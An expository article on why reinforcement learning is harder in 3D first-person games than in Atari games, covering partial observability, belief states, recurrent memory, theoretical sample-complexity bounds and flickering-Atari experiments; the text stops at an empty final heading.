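# Why reinforcement learning is harder in 3D first-person games than in 2D Atari games: partial observability and large state spaces

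## States, observations, memory and reward: the terms needed

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It takes actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Video games are a standard testing ground. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained one network design on seven Atari 2600 games from the screen image and the score, and it beat an expert human player at three of them. Within a few years, agents had reached human scores on most Atari games. Comparable results took longer in games that show a 3D world through a character's eyes. The usual explanation is that a first-person view hides most of the game and a 3D world has far more situations to learn about. This section defines the terms needed to check that explanation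 against experiments.

### States and observations

At each step the agent picks an action, the game moves on, and the agent receives a reward, which in most games is the change in score. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, each multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a number below 1, typically 0.99 or a little higher, so late rewards count for less than early ones. (The expected total is the same as if rewards were not discounted but the game could end after each step with probability 1 − γ.) The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy. Q(s,a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

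The standard model behind all this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write it as a tuple (S, A, T, R):

- S is the state space, the set of all states, where a state is everything about the game at one moment that affects what happens next.
- A is the set of actions, such as the positions of a joystick.
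- T(s'|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'.
- R(s,a) is the reward the agent can expect for taking action a in state s.

"Markov" refers to a property of the state. Once the agent has the current state, knowing the earlier ones as well would not improve its predictions. In an MDP the agent always sees the state. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops that assumption and adds two symbols, for a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O):

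- Ω is the set of observations, where an observation is what the agent receives at one moment, usually one screen image.
- O(o|s') is the probability of observation o when the game has arrived in state s'.

The definition of O used here comes from *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015), by Hausknecht and Stone. Kaelbling and colleagues use a more general definition, in which O also depends on the last action.

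On the Atari console, the state is the contents of 128 bytes of memory, as Hausknecht and Stone point out, while the observation is a picture of 210 by 160 pixels. One picture of the game Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so two different states can produce the same image. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a 3D example, in which a view of a door may fit many places in a maze, and each place may require a different action. This problem is called perceptual aliasing, and it is the reason to distinguish the state space from the set of all images a game can show, since a maze with a thousand identical doors has many states but few images.

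### What the two kinds of game put on the screen

An Atari screen usually shows the whole playing field at once, from the side or from above. In Breakout, the player sees the paddle, the ball and every remaining brick. Some games are exceptions, such as Montezuma's Revenge, which shows one room of a larger building at a time. How much an ordinary Atari game hides has to be tested by experiment.

A first-person camera shows a cone of the world as seen from the character's eyes. In the shooter Doom, this cone is 90 degrees wide on a 4:3 screen and 108 degrees wide on a 16:9 screen, according to Lample and Chaplot (2016) in *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They chose the wider format so that their agent would see more, but 252 of the 360 degrees around the character are still out of view, and walls block much of what lies inside the cone. Turning changes the picture completely,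 even though only the character's heading has changed in the game. An enemy that moves behind the character is no longer in the observation, but it is still part of the state and can still shoot.

Research in this area often uses four test environments. Atari-57 is the standard set of 57 Atari 2600 games, which agents play through a common interface called the Arcade Learning Environment. ViZDoom is a research interface to the 1993 first-person shooter Doom. DMLab-30 is a set of 30 first-person 3D tasks built on DeepMind Lab, which is based on the shooter Quake III. Minecraft is a sandbox game, normally played in first person, in which players gather materials and build things in a world made of blocks. *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2019) treats first-person games in general as POMDPs, which call for memory and efficient exploration.

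### Histories and beliefs

When one observation is not enough, the agent can use its full history of observations and actions. Mnih and colleagues point out that if each complete history counts as a state, the game becomes an ordinary MDP, though a very large one. This works in principle, but a history grows with every step, and the agent will hardly ever meet the same long history twice.

A belief state is a compact substitute. It assigns a probability to every state the game might be in, given the history. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that nothing useful gets lost in the exchange: an agent with the correct belief state would gain no further information about the present from its full history. After action a and observation o, the old belief b becomes a new belief b':

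b'(s') ∝ O(o|s') Σ_s T(s'|s,a) b(s)

The sum gives the probability of each new state after the action, based on the old probabilities. The factor O(o|s') then gives more weight to states that fit the new image and less to those that do not. The sign ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to 1.

Suppose a game has two rooms, A and B, with a door between them. Room A has three red walls and one grey wall, and room B has three grey walls and one red wall. After every action, the agent faces one wall at random and sees only that wall. It starts with no information about which room it is in, so its belief is 0.5 for each room.

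The agent first spins on the spot and sees red. Spinning cannot change which room it is in, so only the image affects the probabilities. Room A gets 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 and room B gets 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Dividing both by their sum gives 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.

Next the agent tries the door, which sticks one time in ten. Before it looks again, the probability of being in room A is 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.30, and the probability of being in room B is 0.70. Then it sees a grey wall. Multiplying by the probability of seeing a grey wall in each room gives 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 for A and 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525 for B. Scaled to sum to 1, these become 0.125 and 0.875. An agent that had only the last image and started from even odds would give room B a probability of 0.75. The increase to 0.875 comes from remembering the red wall and the door.

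An agent can also learn from seeing nothing of interest. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four cells, in which one cell is the goal and the other three look alike. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the three plain cells. It tries to move east twice, and each move works nine times in ten. If it still has not seen the goal, the probability that it is in the easternmost cell, just past the goal, has risen from one third to 0.736.

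Their best-known example shows how much memory a good policy can need. An agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it (a penalty of 100) and one with a prize (a reward of 10). It can also listen, for a penalty of 1, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. The best long-run policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then open the opposite door. If it hears correctly only 65% of the time, the required margin rises to five. With poorer observations, the agent must therefore keep a longer count and take more steps that only provide information. In a first-person game, the corresponding action is turning round to look.

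Agents cannot feasibly compute exact belief states in these games. The belief update requires T and O, and a learning agent knows neither at the start. Even if it knew both, computing the belief and the best policy for it would be intractable for all but small problems, according to *Reinforcement Learning*. Game-playing agents use rougher forms of memory instead.

### Learning from the screen

The 2013 Atari work used the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learns Q-values and plays by taking the action with the highest one. Correct Q-values for the best policy satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus γ times the best value available in the next state, averaged over the states that might follow. Q-learning turns this into a training rule by moving the current estimate Q(s,a) towards the target r + γ max Q(s',a') after each step. A table with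 a row for every state would be impossibly long, so DQN uses a convolutional neural network, a type suited to images, which takes in the screen and outputs one Q-value per action. Consecutive frames are too alike to learn from efficiently, so Mnih and colleagues stored the last million frames and trained on random samples from them, a technique called experience replay. A later version added a second copy of the network that computes the targets and changes only every 10,000 updates, which keeps the targets more stable. During training the agent acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value; in 2013 ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.

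Actor-critic methods learn the policy directly. The actor, a network or part of one, gives a probability for each action, and the critic, another network or part of one, estimates the value of the current state. Training makes an action more likely in similar situations if it leads to a better return than the critic predicted, and less likely if the return is worse. The difference between the actual and predicted returns is an estimate of the action's advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). Weighting each action by the raw return instead would make learning slow, because returns vary so much from one run to the next. In A3C, an influential version that Shao and colleagues describe, several copies of the agent play in parallel, and a bonus for keeping the policy somewhat random encourages exploration. Many agents for first-person games combine an actor-critic method with memory.

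Frame stacking is the simplest such memory. The agent receives the last few screens together, four in most Atari work, so it can detect motion, such as the direction of a ball, from changes in position. Mnih and colleagues reduced each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels and fed the network four at a time. The method needs little extra computation and lets algorithms for MDPs run unchanged. But if an agent acts on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 60 frames a second, the oldest of its four screens is only a fifth of a second old. That is long enough to track a ball, but too short to recall which corridor the character came from.

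A recurrent network carries an internal memory from step to step. The usual kind is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which combines its previous memory h with the new observation o to produce an updated memory, and the agent uses that to pick its action. Hausknecht and Stone built the deep recurrent Q-network by replacing one layer of DQN with an LSTM of the same size and giving it a single frame per step. The design sets no limit on how far back the memory can go, but training does in practice, because the learning signal runs back through a limited number of steps, ten in their case. Unlike a belief state, a recurrent memory contains no explicit record of what the agent is unsure about. *Reinforcement Learning* warns that such agents typically do not plan actions to gain information, although certain kinds of training can produce this behaviour.

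### Finding reward, and scoring the result

Exploration means trying actions whose results are unknown in order to find reward. Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both with Atari games, so neither problem is specific to 3D games. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of actions to reach the first positive reward, which makes exploration hard. In Skiing, missing a gate adds a five-second penalty that appears only at the end of the run, so the agent has to connect it with a turn it made long before.

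Montezuma's Revenge has sparse reward, meaning that random play almost never earns any. One common remedy, reward shaping, adds small rewards for intermediate steps, such as picking up ammunition in a shooter. But a football agent given a bonus for touching the ball may learn to tap it repeatedly instead of trying to score. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a safe form of shaping, in which the researcher gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s'. Over a whole game, these additions cancel except for a constant, so the best policy doesn't change.

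The other remedy is intrinsic reward, which the agent gives itself for novelty or surprise. A simple version gives a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried in the current state. The agent trains on the game's reward plus β times the intrinsic reward, where β sets how much novelty counts. This method doesn't require the researcher to identify useful intermediate steps, but it does require a measure of novelty.

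Comparing agents across games requires a common scale, since a good score is about 30 in one Atari game and tens of thousands in another. The human-normalised score provides it:

(agent − random) / (human − random)

A human-normalized score puts random play at 0% and the human reference player at 100%. For the original Atari results, that player was a professional games tester, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*. *Atari-5* (2022) lists Breakout scores of 1.72 points for random play and 30.5 for the human reference, so an agent with 300 points scores about 1,036%. In Private Eye, the two reference scores are 24.9 and 69,571.3, so an agent with 1,000 points scores 1.4%.

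Scores can therefore be far above 100% in some games and near zero in others, so averages can mislead. Shao and colleagues list DQN at a mean of 228% and a median of 79% across the 57 Atari games. A few very high scores pull up the mean, but the agent scores below the human reference in at least half the games. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that this reference may underestimate what people can do. Researchers have kept using it, which keeps new results comparable with old ones. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), for example, takes its random and human scores from the early DQN work.

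## Why hidden information and many states slow learning

Explanations of why 3D games are hard often run together three obstacles. An agent can face any one of them without the others:

- Hidden information: the current observation does not determine the state. A maze with only twenty cells has this problem if the cells look alike.
- Many states: the game can be in a huge number of different situations. Chess has this problem, although both players see the whole board.
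- Many images: one situation can look different from moment to moment. A game with just two states, a door open or a door closed, has this problem if the wallpaper changes at random at every step.

First-person games usually combine all three problems, but the remedies differ. Memory helps with hidden information but does not reduce the number of states. A network that recognises every image correctly still cannot detect what is behind the character. The amount of training data needed also differs, and theory can quantify part of it.

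### The T-maze

The T-maze is about the simplest test of hidden information. The agent starts at one end of a corridor and walks to a junction, where it turns up or down. A prize is equally likely to be on either side. A cue in the first cell shows which side it is on, and after that cell the maze looks the same wherever the prize is. Bakker (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, used this test to show that an agent with an LSTM can act on something it saw much earlier. In the version that *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) describes, the corridor length is 10, and the agent gets +4 for the correct turn and −0.1 for the wrong one.

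At the junction, an agent without memory receives the same observation whichever side the prize is on, so it must turn up with the same probability p in both cases. Its chance of success is

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

whatever the value of p. Ignoring discounting, its expected reward is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 1.95, while an agent that remembers the cue gets 4. More training will not close this gap, and neither will a better image network.

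Frame stacking works here only if the stack reaches back to the first cell. For a corridor of length L, that takes L + 2 frames, according to *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025), so this maze needs 12. The four frames usually stacked in Atari work would be enough for a corridor of length 2. Longer stacks make the networks very large and hard to train. *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (2025) reports that running averages of past observations, weighted toward recent ones, beat frame stacking in experiments on a task that needed long memory.

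An agent may also store the cue outside its own network. If it can walk along the left wall after one cue and the right wall after the other, it can use its position at the junction to decide where to turn. The T-maze in *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) prevents this by starting the agent in a separate room and stopping it from acting on the cue for a set number of steps. Most first-person games allow this strategy, since the agent can keep facing the door it means to use.

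Remembering one cue for one episode is also an easy memory task. In the Endless T-Maze, from *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent walks through a chain of corridors, and each new cue makes the previous one useless. The agent has to remember the current cue and then replace it when the next one appears. A player in a shooter does the same with an enemy's last known position.

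*Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (2026) gives a lower bound on how much reward an agent loses by having too little memory. The bound depends on how uncertain the best action remains, given the agent's memory and current observation, and on how often the agent gets into such situations. In the T-maze, the best action is uncertain at only one step, but all the reward depends on that step. A Doom agent cannot see most of its surroundings at any step, but this does not reduce its reward as long as what is behind it would not change its next move. The share of the world out of view is therefore a poor measure of how much a game's hidden information matters.

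### The combination lock

The T-maze is hard only for an agent without enough memory, but POMDP theory shows that other problems with hidden states are hard for any agent.

Hidden information makes the best policy harder to compute, even when the rules are already known. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the computing time grows polynomially with the size of the problem if the states are visible, but that the problem is PSPACE-complete if they are only partly visible. This means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it, and most computer scientists believe there is none. Finding the best policy without memory is still NP-hard, as Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022) note in their review of earlier work in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement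 Learning Not Scary?*

A learning agent does not know the rules, so it also needs data. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, constructed a game that shows how much data it can need. The game works like a combination lock:

1. It lasts H steps, and the agent has A actions to choose from at each step.
2. At each step the game is in either a good state or a bad state, and both produce the same image. It starts in the good state.
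3. In the good state, one action leads to the next good state, and every other action leads to a bad one. The agent does not know which action is the right one, and it can differ from step to step.
4. No action leads from a bad state back to a good one.
5. All rewards before the end are zero. At the end, the agent receives a reward of 1 with probability ½ + ε if every action was right, and with probability ½ otherwise.

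An agent that gets the first 19 of 20 actions right sees exactly the same images as one that goes wrong at the first step, so it cannot work out the combination one action at a time. It has to treat each of the A^H possible sequences as a separate option and find the one that is rewarded slightly more often than the others. The number of episodes it needs therefore grows as A^H/ε². With three actions and 20 steps, a game with only 40 states has 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences.

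The agent has no sign of which actions were right, and perfect memory would not help. It already knows every action it has taken, and because the lock's transitions are not random, those actions determine the state.

Suppose that a red light comes on in every bad state. Ignoring the noise in the final reward, an agent can try each action at the first step, keep the one that leaves the light off, and repeat this at each later step. It needs at most 60 episodes. The lock still has 40 states and still gives its only informative reward at the end, so hidden information accounts for the whole difference between 60 episodes and billions.

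However, this only holds for an agent that uses the light. An agent that acts at random until it gets a reward will still find the right sequence only about once in 3.5 billion episodes. The standard Atari agents explore in roughly this way, so a sparse reward can slow their learning as much as hidden information does. Exploration bonuses are meant to make such agents explore more systematically.

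The amount of data needed can grow exponentially even when the agent does not have to explore. *Revealing After Overwriting* (2026) proves that, for one family of POMDPs, estimating how good a given policy is from recordings of other policies' play requires data that grows as 4^(H−1)/ε². At H = 11 steps, 4^(H−1) is already about a million.

### When the observations reveal enough

The lock is an extreme case, and much of the later theory is about what would make a POMDP easier. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (Efroni, Jin and colleagues, 2022) studies games in which the last m observations and the actions between them determine the state. One example is a robot with a first-person camera, which needs a few images in a row to judge its own speed, much as an Atari agent needs stacked frames to see which way a ball is moving.

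In such a game, the agent can treat each window of m observations as one large state and use an ordinary algorithm for MDPs. The experience this requires grows with O^m × A^m, where O is the number of different images and A is the number of actions. Efroni and colleagues also designed an algorithm that removes the factor O^m and so works for games with any number of images. The factor A^m remains, and they proved that it is unavoidable for some games of this type.

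With three actions, a window of four steps gives 3^4 = 81, and a window of 20 steps gives the same 3.5 billion as the lock. With the 18 actions of a full Atari joystick, even four steps give about 105,000. These figures are factors in a worst-case bound, not numbers of episodes. With three actions, each extra step of memory triples that bound. If an agent makes seven decisions a second, 20 steps last less than three seconds. Players of first-person games often have to remember things for longer, and no window can reveal an enemy that has never been on the screen.

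Liu and colleagues instead study POMDPs they call weakly revealing, in which different hidden situations produce images with different frequencies, even if no single image identifies the situation. A number α measures how different the frequencies are. In the two-room example from the previous section, the agent sees a red wall 75% of the time in room A and 25% in room B, so α = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If both rooms had two red and two grey walls, α would be 0, and the agent could never tell from the walls which room it was in.

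For weakly revealing POMDPs, Liu and colleagues proved that the number of episodes an agent needs grows only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and images, the length of the game, and 1/α. Their algorithm keeps every model of the game that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. It then picks the model that predicts the highest achievable reward and plays the best policy for it. If the actual reward is lower than predicted, the new data help to rule that model out. The algorithm uses data efficiently, but picking the model can take exponentially long.

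An agent can sometimes use a sequence of images to distinguish states that look the same in a single image. For example, two identical doors become easy to tell apart once the agent has walked through them. Liu and colleagues extended their result to cases where the next m observations distinguish the states, but the amount of experience needed then includes a factor of A^m, where A is the number of actions. They also proved that some exponential dependence on m is unavoidable.

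*Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) covers agents that can choose to measure the hidden state, and these agents again need only a polynomial amount of data. Turning around to look is a weaker form of measurement because it reveals only part of the state. In a simulator, the researcher can also train an expert that sees the full state, then train the real agent to copy it from observations alone. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated walking tasks. The better method depended mainly on how random the hidden dynamics were.

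These worst-case bounds describe the hardest game in a class, so they don't predict how hard a particular game will be. The hardest games are like the lock, where nothing on the screen shows whether an action was right or wrong. Liu and colleagues call such cases "pathological". In a real shooter, a player who takes a wrong turn sees a different room, and a player who hits an enemy sees it fall. Even the T-maze is much easier than its bound suggests. It needs a window of 12 frames, and 3^12 is 531,441, but the agent only has to learn which turn goes with each of two cues.

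### Many images, few states

A first-person game can show an enormous number of different images. In theory, this need not make learning slower. Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved a bound for games in which the current image is enough to choose the best action, the transitions have no randomness, and the agent has a list of N candidate Q-functions that includes the correct one. The number of episodes grows with

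M A² H⁶ log N / ε³

where M is the largest number of hidden states at any step and ε is now the loss in reward that the researcher will accept. The number of images does not appear. If two images come from the same state, they lead to the same futures, so a function that treats them alike can apply what the agent learned from one to the other. The algorithm keeps discarding candidates whose predictions do not fit the rewards that follow.

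In practice, images do make learning harder, and the formula suggests this is partly because the agent has to learn which images belong together. The log N term accounts for this, and it can be large. A network with a million 32-bit weights can represent up to 2^32,000,000 functions, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million, although counting functions this way exaggerates the difficulty for real networks. The algorithm also has to go through the candidates one by one, which is impossible for a list that long. Practical agents instead adjust a single network step by step, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover them.

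Exploration is also harder, because a systematic explorer has to recognise whether it has been in a state before. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that the exploration methods with good guarantees for MDPs become intractable with camera images, because the amount of data they need depends on the number of distinct observations. The problem is worse in a first-person game than in an Atari game, because even a slight turn changes most of the pixels, while a moving ball in Breakout changes only a few. An agent that simply counted visits to each image would therefore treat almost every step as new.

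### Why the number of states predicts little

A 3D game also has a great many underlying states. If a character can stand at 100 × 100 positions and face in 360 directions, there are 3.6 million combinations, and adding one enemy with the same freedom makes about 13 trillion. Atari games also have large state spaces by this measure. The console's 128 bytes of memory can hold 2^1024 different contents, a number with 309 digits, although any one game reaches only a tiny fraction of them.

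Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested how well the number of states predicts difficulty. They took 155 short tasks from Atari, Procgen (2D games with generated levels) and MiniGrid (small grid worlds), and wrote a program to list every reachable state in each. The counts ranged from tens to tens of millions. They then trained DQN and PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used actor-critic method) on every task for up to five million steps.

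A standard bound that multiplies the number of states, the number of actions and the length of the task had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the number of steps PPO needed. Its estimates were often roughly the right size, typically off by a factor of 20, but they barely separated easier tasks from harder ones. Laidlaw and colleagues' measure, the effective horizon, had a correlation of 0.81. For DQN, the correlations were 0.31 for the bound and 0.74 for the effective horizon.

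The effective horizon is defined using a simple method of play. At each step, the agent tries every sequence of k actions, finishes the game m times at random after each one, and averages the returns. It then takes the first action of the best sequence. For a task of T steps, this requires T² × A^H steps of play, where H = k + log_A m and no longer stands for the length of the game. The effective horizon is the smallest H with which the method finds the best policy at least half the time. It is low when random play is enough to identify the better action, and high when the agent has to plan far ahead before random play becomes informative.

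In 104 of the 155 tasks, an agent would play perfectly if it always chose the action with the best average result when followed by random play. PPO found the best policy in 80 of those 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51.

Four of the Atari tasks show how little the number of states can mean:

| Task | States | Effective horizon (upper bound) | Steps PPO needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist, 10 steps | 4,240,000 | 3.5 | 99,000 |
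| Freeway, 50 steps | 34,000 | 8.1 | under 1.5 million |
| Atlantis, 30 steps | 4,560 | 23 | not solved in 5 million |
| Pong, 30 steps | 2,010 | 14.9 | under 500,000 |

PPO learned Bank Heist quickly, even though it has about 900 times as many states as Atlantis. In Atlantis, the agent would have to try sequences of 19 actions before it could identify the right choice from random play. Worst-case bounds can also be far off. For a game as long as the Freeway task, the bound is about 10^25 steps.

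The effective horizon implies that learning Pong takes roughly five billion steps, thousands of times too many. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that PPO and DQN learn to hit the ball once and reuse that skill in later rallies, while the effective horizon treats every step as a separate problem.

The effective horizon also depends on the reward, unlike a count of states. It is about as long as the game if only one sequence of actions earns a point, but it hardly grows with the game's length if every correct action earns one. Laidlaw and colleagues added shaping rewards to the MiniGrid tasks in 77 ways, and the effective horizon partly predicted how the amount of training needed changed, with a correlation of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

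All 155 tasks were deterministic, lasted at most 200 steps, and came from 2D games. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the idea to games with randomness but still leaves out the first-person view. A large state space may well slow learning in 3D games, but the number of states alone is weak evidence that it does.

### Rewards that arrive late

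In a large 3D world, a character may have to walk a long way before an earlier choice leads to a reward, and discounting reduces the value of delayed rewards. If an agent makes seven decisions a second, a reward that arrives 30 seconds after an action is 210 steps away. A discount factor of 0.99 reduces it to 0.99^210 ≈ 0.12 of its value, and a factor of 0.997 reduces it to 0.997^210 ≈ 0.53. Discounting does not reduce rewards more in 3D games for the same delay. An Atari agent that acts on every fourth frame makes 15 decisions a second, so 30 seconds are 450 steps, and a factor of 0.99 leaves about 0.01 of the reward's value.

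Delayed rewards alone do not have to make learning hard. Laidlaw and colleagues worked through a task in which every correct action earns a point, then moved all the points to the end of the game. The effective horizon stayed nearly the same. In that example, only the number of correct actions affects the final score.

Unrelated rewards make a delayed reward harder to learn from. Suppose one action earns a point 210 steps later and another earns nothing. With no other rewards, one try of each is enough to tell them apart. Now suppose that at each of the 210 steps before that reward, the agent also has a 50% chance of getting a point whichever action it chose. These extra points add a variance of 210 × 0.25 = 52.5 to the return, a standard deviation of about 7 points, which is much larger than the one-point difference the agent has to detect. To separate the two averages by two standard errors,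 the agent has to try each action about 8σ²/d² times, where σ² is the variance and d is the difference between the averages. That is 420 tries of each action without discounting, about 850 with a discount factor of 0.997, and about 6,700 with 0.99, because discounting shrinks the late reward far more than the noise before it. Later experiments on long delays test remedies for this problem.

A critic can remove much of this noise by predicting the unrelated rewards, which then cancel out of the advantage. But its input must contain enough information to predict them. If the next points depend on an enemy behind the character, a critic that receives only the current image cannot predict them, and the noise remains.

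With hidden state, a single value estimate also has to cover two different situations. In the T-maze, a critic without memory gives the junction a value of 1.95, the average of the two cases. Suppose the agent goes up at the junction. If the prize is there, the return is 2.05 higher than predicted, and training makes going up more likely. If the prize is on the other side, the return is 2.05 lower than predicted, and training makes going up less likely. The two updates cancel on average, however long training goes on.

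The error then spreads to earlier steps. An agent that always turns up gets an actual return of 4 after an "up" cue and −0.1 after a "down" cue, so if it learns from complete returns, it will notice that the cue matters. If it learns as DQN does, from the estimated value of the next step, it estimates 1.95 in both cases because the next cell looks the same. Many algorithms mix the two approaches, weighted by a number λ that ranges from 0 (only the next estimate) to 1 (only actual rewards). *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) measures partial observability by how much value estimates at different λ disagree. This disagreement is zero when the agent sees the full state, and in the T-maze it grows as more of the state is hidden. According to the 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Q-learning that treats observations as states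 may never settle on fixed values, and in some simple environments it oscillates.

An agent given a memory may not use it. In *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026), PPO agents trained for ten million steps on a task with a hidden variable. Some saw only the current observation, and others saw the last 32, which contained enough information to estimate the hidden variable. The two groups did equally well at the same λ. Changing λ made a clear difference, while the benefit of frame stacking varied with the implementation. An LSTM agent in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also seemed not to use its memory. It was tested in a 3D version of the water maze, a test from animal research in which the subject has to find its way back to a hidden platform, and it kept circling the maze at roughly the same distance from the centre.

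## Atari with missing frames: how much a 2D game hides

Standard Atari agents treat each game as an MDP and use the last four screens as the state. The actual state is the console's 128 bytes of memory, so this works only if four screens show everything in those bytes that affects play. Hausknecht and Stone looked through the 49 games DQN had been tested on by 2015 and could not identify one where four screens were not enough. The only clear case they knew of was Blackjack, where the dealer's cards are hidden, but the Arcade Learning Environment did not support that game.

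To study hidden information in Atari, researchers had to add some. At each step, the agent received either the normal screen or a blank one, with equal probability. In Pong, a player needs at least two visible screens to work out how fast the ball is moving. A stack of four screens contains at least two visible ones only 69% of the time, compared with 99% for a stack of ten.

### Training an agent on single frames

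The deep recurrent Q-network, or DRQN, receives only one screen per step, so its convolutional layers cannot detect motion and its LSTM has to do it instead. After training on flickering Pong, some of the LSTM's units responded to events such as the ball bouncing off a paddle or the agent missing it.

Experience replay must change for such a network, because a memory can only be trained on sequences. Hausknecht and Stone tried two methods. One replayed a stored episode from its beginning and carried the memory forward, which gives up the random sampling that keeps DQN stable. The other started at a random point with an empty memory and trained on ten steps, which makes it hard to learn anything that takes longer than that. Both worked about equally well, and they used the ten-step version for all their results. At 15 decisions a second, ten steps last two-thirds of a second, so the experiment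 tests only very short memory.

Longer memory made training slower. One training pass took 77 milliseconds for DRQN and 14 milliseconds for a DQN with four frames. A network with ten stacked frames, trained over 30 steps, would have needed more than 56 days to finish its ten million updates.

### What flicker cost

For flickering Pong, Hausknecht and Stone compared DRQN with a DQN that received the last ten screens, so both had the same history to work from. DRQN averaged 12.1 points and DQN −9.9, on a scale from −21 to 21. Across ten flickering games, however, they found no systematic gain from the recurrent network. Only one other difference was statistically significant, and it favoured DQN. These are the scores for Pong and five of the other games:

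| Game | DQN, normal | DQN, flickering | DRQN, normal | DRQN, flickering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | not reported | −9.9 | not reported | 12.1 |
| Beam Rider | 6,923 | 1,686 | 3,269 | 618 |
| Frostbite | 519 | 436 | 2,875 | 414 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,363 | 1,824 | 2,048 | 1,739 |
| Asteroids | 1,070 | 1,010 | 1,020 | 1,032 |
| Chopper Command | 1,460 | 1,450 | 2,070 | 1,330 |

The two agents also did about equally well on most of the normal games. The large exceptions were Frostbite, where DRQN scored more than five times as much as DQN, and Beam Rider, where it scored less than half as much. Memory doesn't obviously explain either difference. In Frostbite, the player jumps between moving icebergs to build an igloo, then enters it to reach the next level. DRQN's score rose sharply after about 12,000 episodes, when the agent learned to finish the first level reliably.

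Flicker reduced DQN's score by three-quarters in Beam Rider but hardly at all in Asteroids or Chopper Command, partly because some of these agents already scored poorly without it. In Chopper Command, the original DQN had scored 6,687, more than four times as much as Hausknecht and Stone's version did with every screen visible.

They also tested agents trained on normal screens on flickering ones, without further training. Both kinds of agent scored much lower, but averaged over nine games, DRQN kept a larger share of its original score at every rate of flicker. In the reverse test, a DRQN trained on flickering Pong improved as more screens became visible, and played almost perfectly when it could see all of them. A recurrent network may therefore handle changes in observation quality better, even if it has no general advantage during training.

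Flicker lowered DRQN's scores partly because its memory receives only images, while the belief update also depends on the agent's last action. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, fed the previous action into the LSTM along with each screen. On flickering Frostbite, this raised the score from 673.5 to 2,002.5, close to the 2,290.5 that the same design reached on the normal game. On flickering Pong it scored 7, still far below its 18.5 with every screen visible. When they ran DRQN themselves on flickering Pong, it scored only 1.6, compared with 12.1 in the original experiment, so small differences in these tables are weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

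### Off-screen rooms and carried items

The four-frame claim is based on a search that found no counterexample, and games with several rooms are the natural place to look for one. Montezuma's Revenge shows one room at a time, and the player carries keys between rooms. *POPGym* (2023), a collection of partially observable tasks, nevertheless counts such games as nearly fully observable because the screen also displays the score and the items the player is carrying.

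The information a game displays on screen can greatly affect an agent's score. In Crafter, a 2D survival game modelled on Minecraft, the agent normally sees the nearby terrain and a list of what it has collected. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* reports that cropping out the list lowered scores, and that agents with memory recovered part of the loss.

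But if two rooms each hold an item worth the same number of points, the player can't tell from the displayed score which item is gone. Four frames of the current room don't show this either, and the player would need to know it to decide where to go next. "Nearly fully observable" therefore describes these games better than "fully observable". Zhu and colleagues also doubt the general claim, pointing out that in Asteroids, parts of the image disappear for several frames in a row.

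Four frames could be enough for good play even if they leave out some information, since hidden information matters only if it would change the agent's next move. But removing the memory from R2D2, a later recurrent agent, lowered its scores on Atari games too, which suggests memory is useful even there.

### Why flicker is a weak stand-in for a first-person view

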